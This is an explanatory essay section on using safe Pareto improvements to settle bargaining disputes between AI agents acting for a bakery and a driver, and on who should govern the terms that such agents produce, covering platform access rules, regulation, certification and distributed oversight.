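### Changing both sides' instructions at once

Two principals could avoid one-sided sacrifices by changing both agents' instructions together, but they may disagree about what would happen otherwise. If each expects to win a stand-off, neither will accept an even split. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around this called a safe Pareto improvement, a change that makes no principal worse off, and makes at least one better off in some cases, however the agents would have behaved without it.

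*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of chicken whose numbers fit a dispute between the bakery and the driver. Each assistant can hold out or give way. If both hold out, the dispute ruins the day and costs each side £9. An overnight run is also possible, and would be worth £8 to the bakery and nothing to the driver. The driver's assistant would never agree to it unpaid, because giving way always earns the driver more.

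Under the agreement, each assistant privately writes down whether it would hold out or give way, and they reveal their choices together. The owners have committed to carrying out a replacement for each result. Payoffs are in pounds, with the bakery's first.

| What the assistants write | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the owners do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold out | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots, with 5 chances in 12 of the full dispute and 7 in 12 of both giving way |
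| Only the bakery's holds out | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Overnight run, and the bakery pays £3 |
| Only the driver's holds out | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Overnight run, and the bakery pays £5 |
| Both give way | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Overnight run, and the bakery pays £4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus £2.50. More generally, if *u* is a principal's old payoff, the new one must be *mu* + *b*, where *m* is positive and no payoff falls. A change of this form does not affect the agents' incentives, so an assistant should still hold out only if it is more than 83% sure that the other will give way.

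This is also why the owners keep a penalty for holding out. If they replaced the first row with £4 each, holding out would always pay more than giving way, and the assistants would bargain differently.

The owners don't have to agree about who would have won. An owner who is certain of winning £5 would reject an even split of £4 each. Under this agreement, that owner loses nothing and gains if the prediction is wrong.

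The agreement does not settle what a fair division would be. Whichever side would have won still gets more, although the gap narrows from £4 to £2 in this example. The owners could also choose a different safe improvement, such as one that adds £2 to the driver's payoff in every row and nothing to the bakery's, or the reverse, so they may still have to bargain over which change to make even if they agree that some change is worthwhile.

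Sometimes no such change is possible. Without the overnight run, the last three rows would all have the highest available total, £6. The owners could not improve any of those rows for one side without hurting the other, and because they must preserve incentives, they could not improve the first row either. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that principals can often get around this by selling an outside investor a contract whose payout depends on what the agents choose.

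The method assumes that agents will play two games with the same structure in the same way. This is reasonable for an ideal bargainer, but language models changed their prices substantially in response to a few words in a prompt. Owners would need to test their assistants on both games before relying on the method. The guarantee also covers only the parties to the agreement. If two shops agreed to replace a price war with something milder, their customers would lose the low prices.

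One way to put the idea into practice is to let the agents act on preferences unrelated to their principals', as in Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework, while the principals judge the outcomes by their own preferences (*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, 2025). Another is "renegotiation", described in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), in which the agents bargain as usual and, only if they fail to coordinate, switch to an outcome that is better for both.

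A mediator could also choose the outcome. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes one that works out what each party would have got without it, rules out anything worse for those who delegated to it, and picks the remaining option with the highest total. If both assistants had held out in the example, this mediator would order the unpaid overnight run, which gives the bakery £8 and the driver nothing. A mediator with a formula that favoured equality could choose £3 each instead. Both results are better for each side than losing £9, so whoever writes the formula decides how the benefit is divided.

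### Who should have authority over the terms?

A platform is the obvious candidate to write such a formula, since it can see every bargain on its own system and change its rules quickly. But it can't govern deals made elsewhere, and it may profit from terms that hurt some of its users. It also controls which agents may take part, so a booking platform could admit only its own assistant and prevent the driver from bringing one that bargained harder.

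*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes this struggle over access in the United States, where platforms block agents, often secretly, and developers look for ways around the blocks. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes three principles:

- **Delegation:** People who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent.
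- **Transparency:** Platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should identify themselves and show that someone has authorised them.
- **Proportional restriction:** Platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means that works.

Preventing fraud or an overloaded server would justify a restriction, but protecting the platform from competition would not.

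Public law could make these principles binding on every platform, though probably slowly. The FTC could act against a platform that advertises open access while secretly blocking agents, because this could mislead customers. But it can't declare a general right of access on its own, and appeals courts have recently struck down several of its major rules. A preliminary injunction in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity suggests that an agent may need permission from both the user and the platform. New legislation could change that, and Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill on access for AI agents in June 2026.

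Platforms object that agents are expensive to serve. Some told the paper's researchers that an agent answering one user's question can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Agents also don't look at advertisements, which fund much of the web. The researchers reply that agents could make small payments for the content they use.

A more basic objection is that access does not determine the terms on which agents deal with one another. The delegation principle treats an agent as a tool for doing what its user could already do, which makes sense for one agent at a time, but conventions come from many agents acting together. Ten thousand copies of a model might all reject the same offer within a second, which ten thousand shoppers could not do. A platform could restrict agents if it had evidence that this was harmful, but it would have a commercial interest in the decision.

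An independent body would not have that conflict. According to Colliander, Project Swap's researchers compare agents with human intermediaries. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether they have understood their clients. Such tests would protect users from disloyal or incompetent agents, but an agent could pass them all and still help maintain a going rate that harms the other side or outsiders.

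Baronchelli argues that principals authorise their agents' bargains but not the terms that grow out of them, and thinks no single authority should govern those terms. Hobbes's remedy for disorder was one sovereign, but Baronchelli expects several, with a few platforms each controlling their own agents tightly and nobody able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli instead proposes governance modelled on markets, where different institutions hold different powers, and would test it by whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach a person with the authority to put it right.

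In the delivery market, the platform might set the default booking procedure, a regulator might inspect the records, and an independent panel might hear complaints, so that the platform would no longer judge its own rules. But dividing powers can leave gaps, since each institution may think a problem belongs to another. If the driver's assistant runs on one company's model and the bakery's on another's, both developers could blame the platform.

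Complaints may also come too late. Baronchelli recalls the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped cause a plunge in US markets that largely reversed within about half an hour. In another case, two booksellers' pricing programs responded to each other until a biology textbook was priced at more than $23 million on Amazon. No panel could hear a complaint quickly enough to stop a crash like the one in 2010, so a market also needs automatic limits that people set in advance.

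Slow harms raise the opposite problem, because people may never notice them. In Project Deal, participants with weaker agents rated their deals as fair as other participants rated theirs. Being able to complain would do little for them unless someone else compared results across the market. A regulator with the records of thousands of delivery runs could check whether drivers with similar costs got different prices, and whether a discount had continued after the difference in agents that caused it was gone. Without those records, a driver who complained about being paid £57 could show only that £57 was the usual price.
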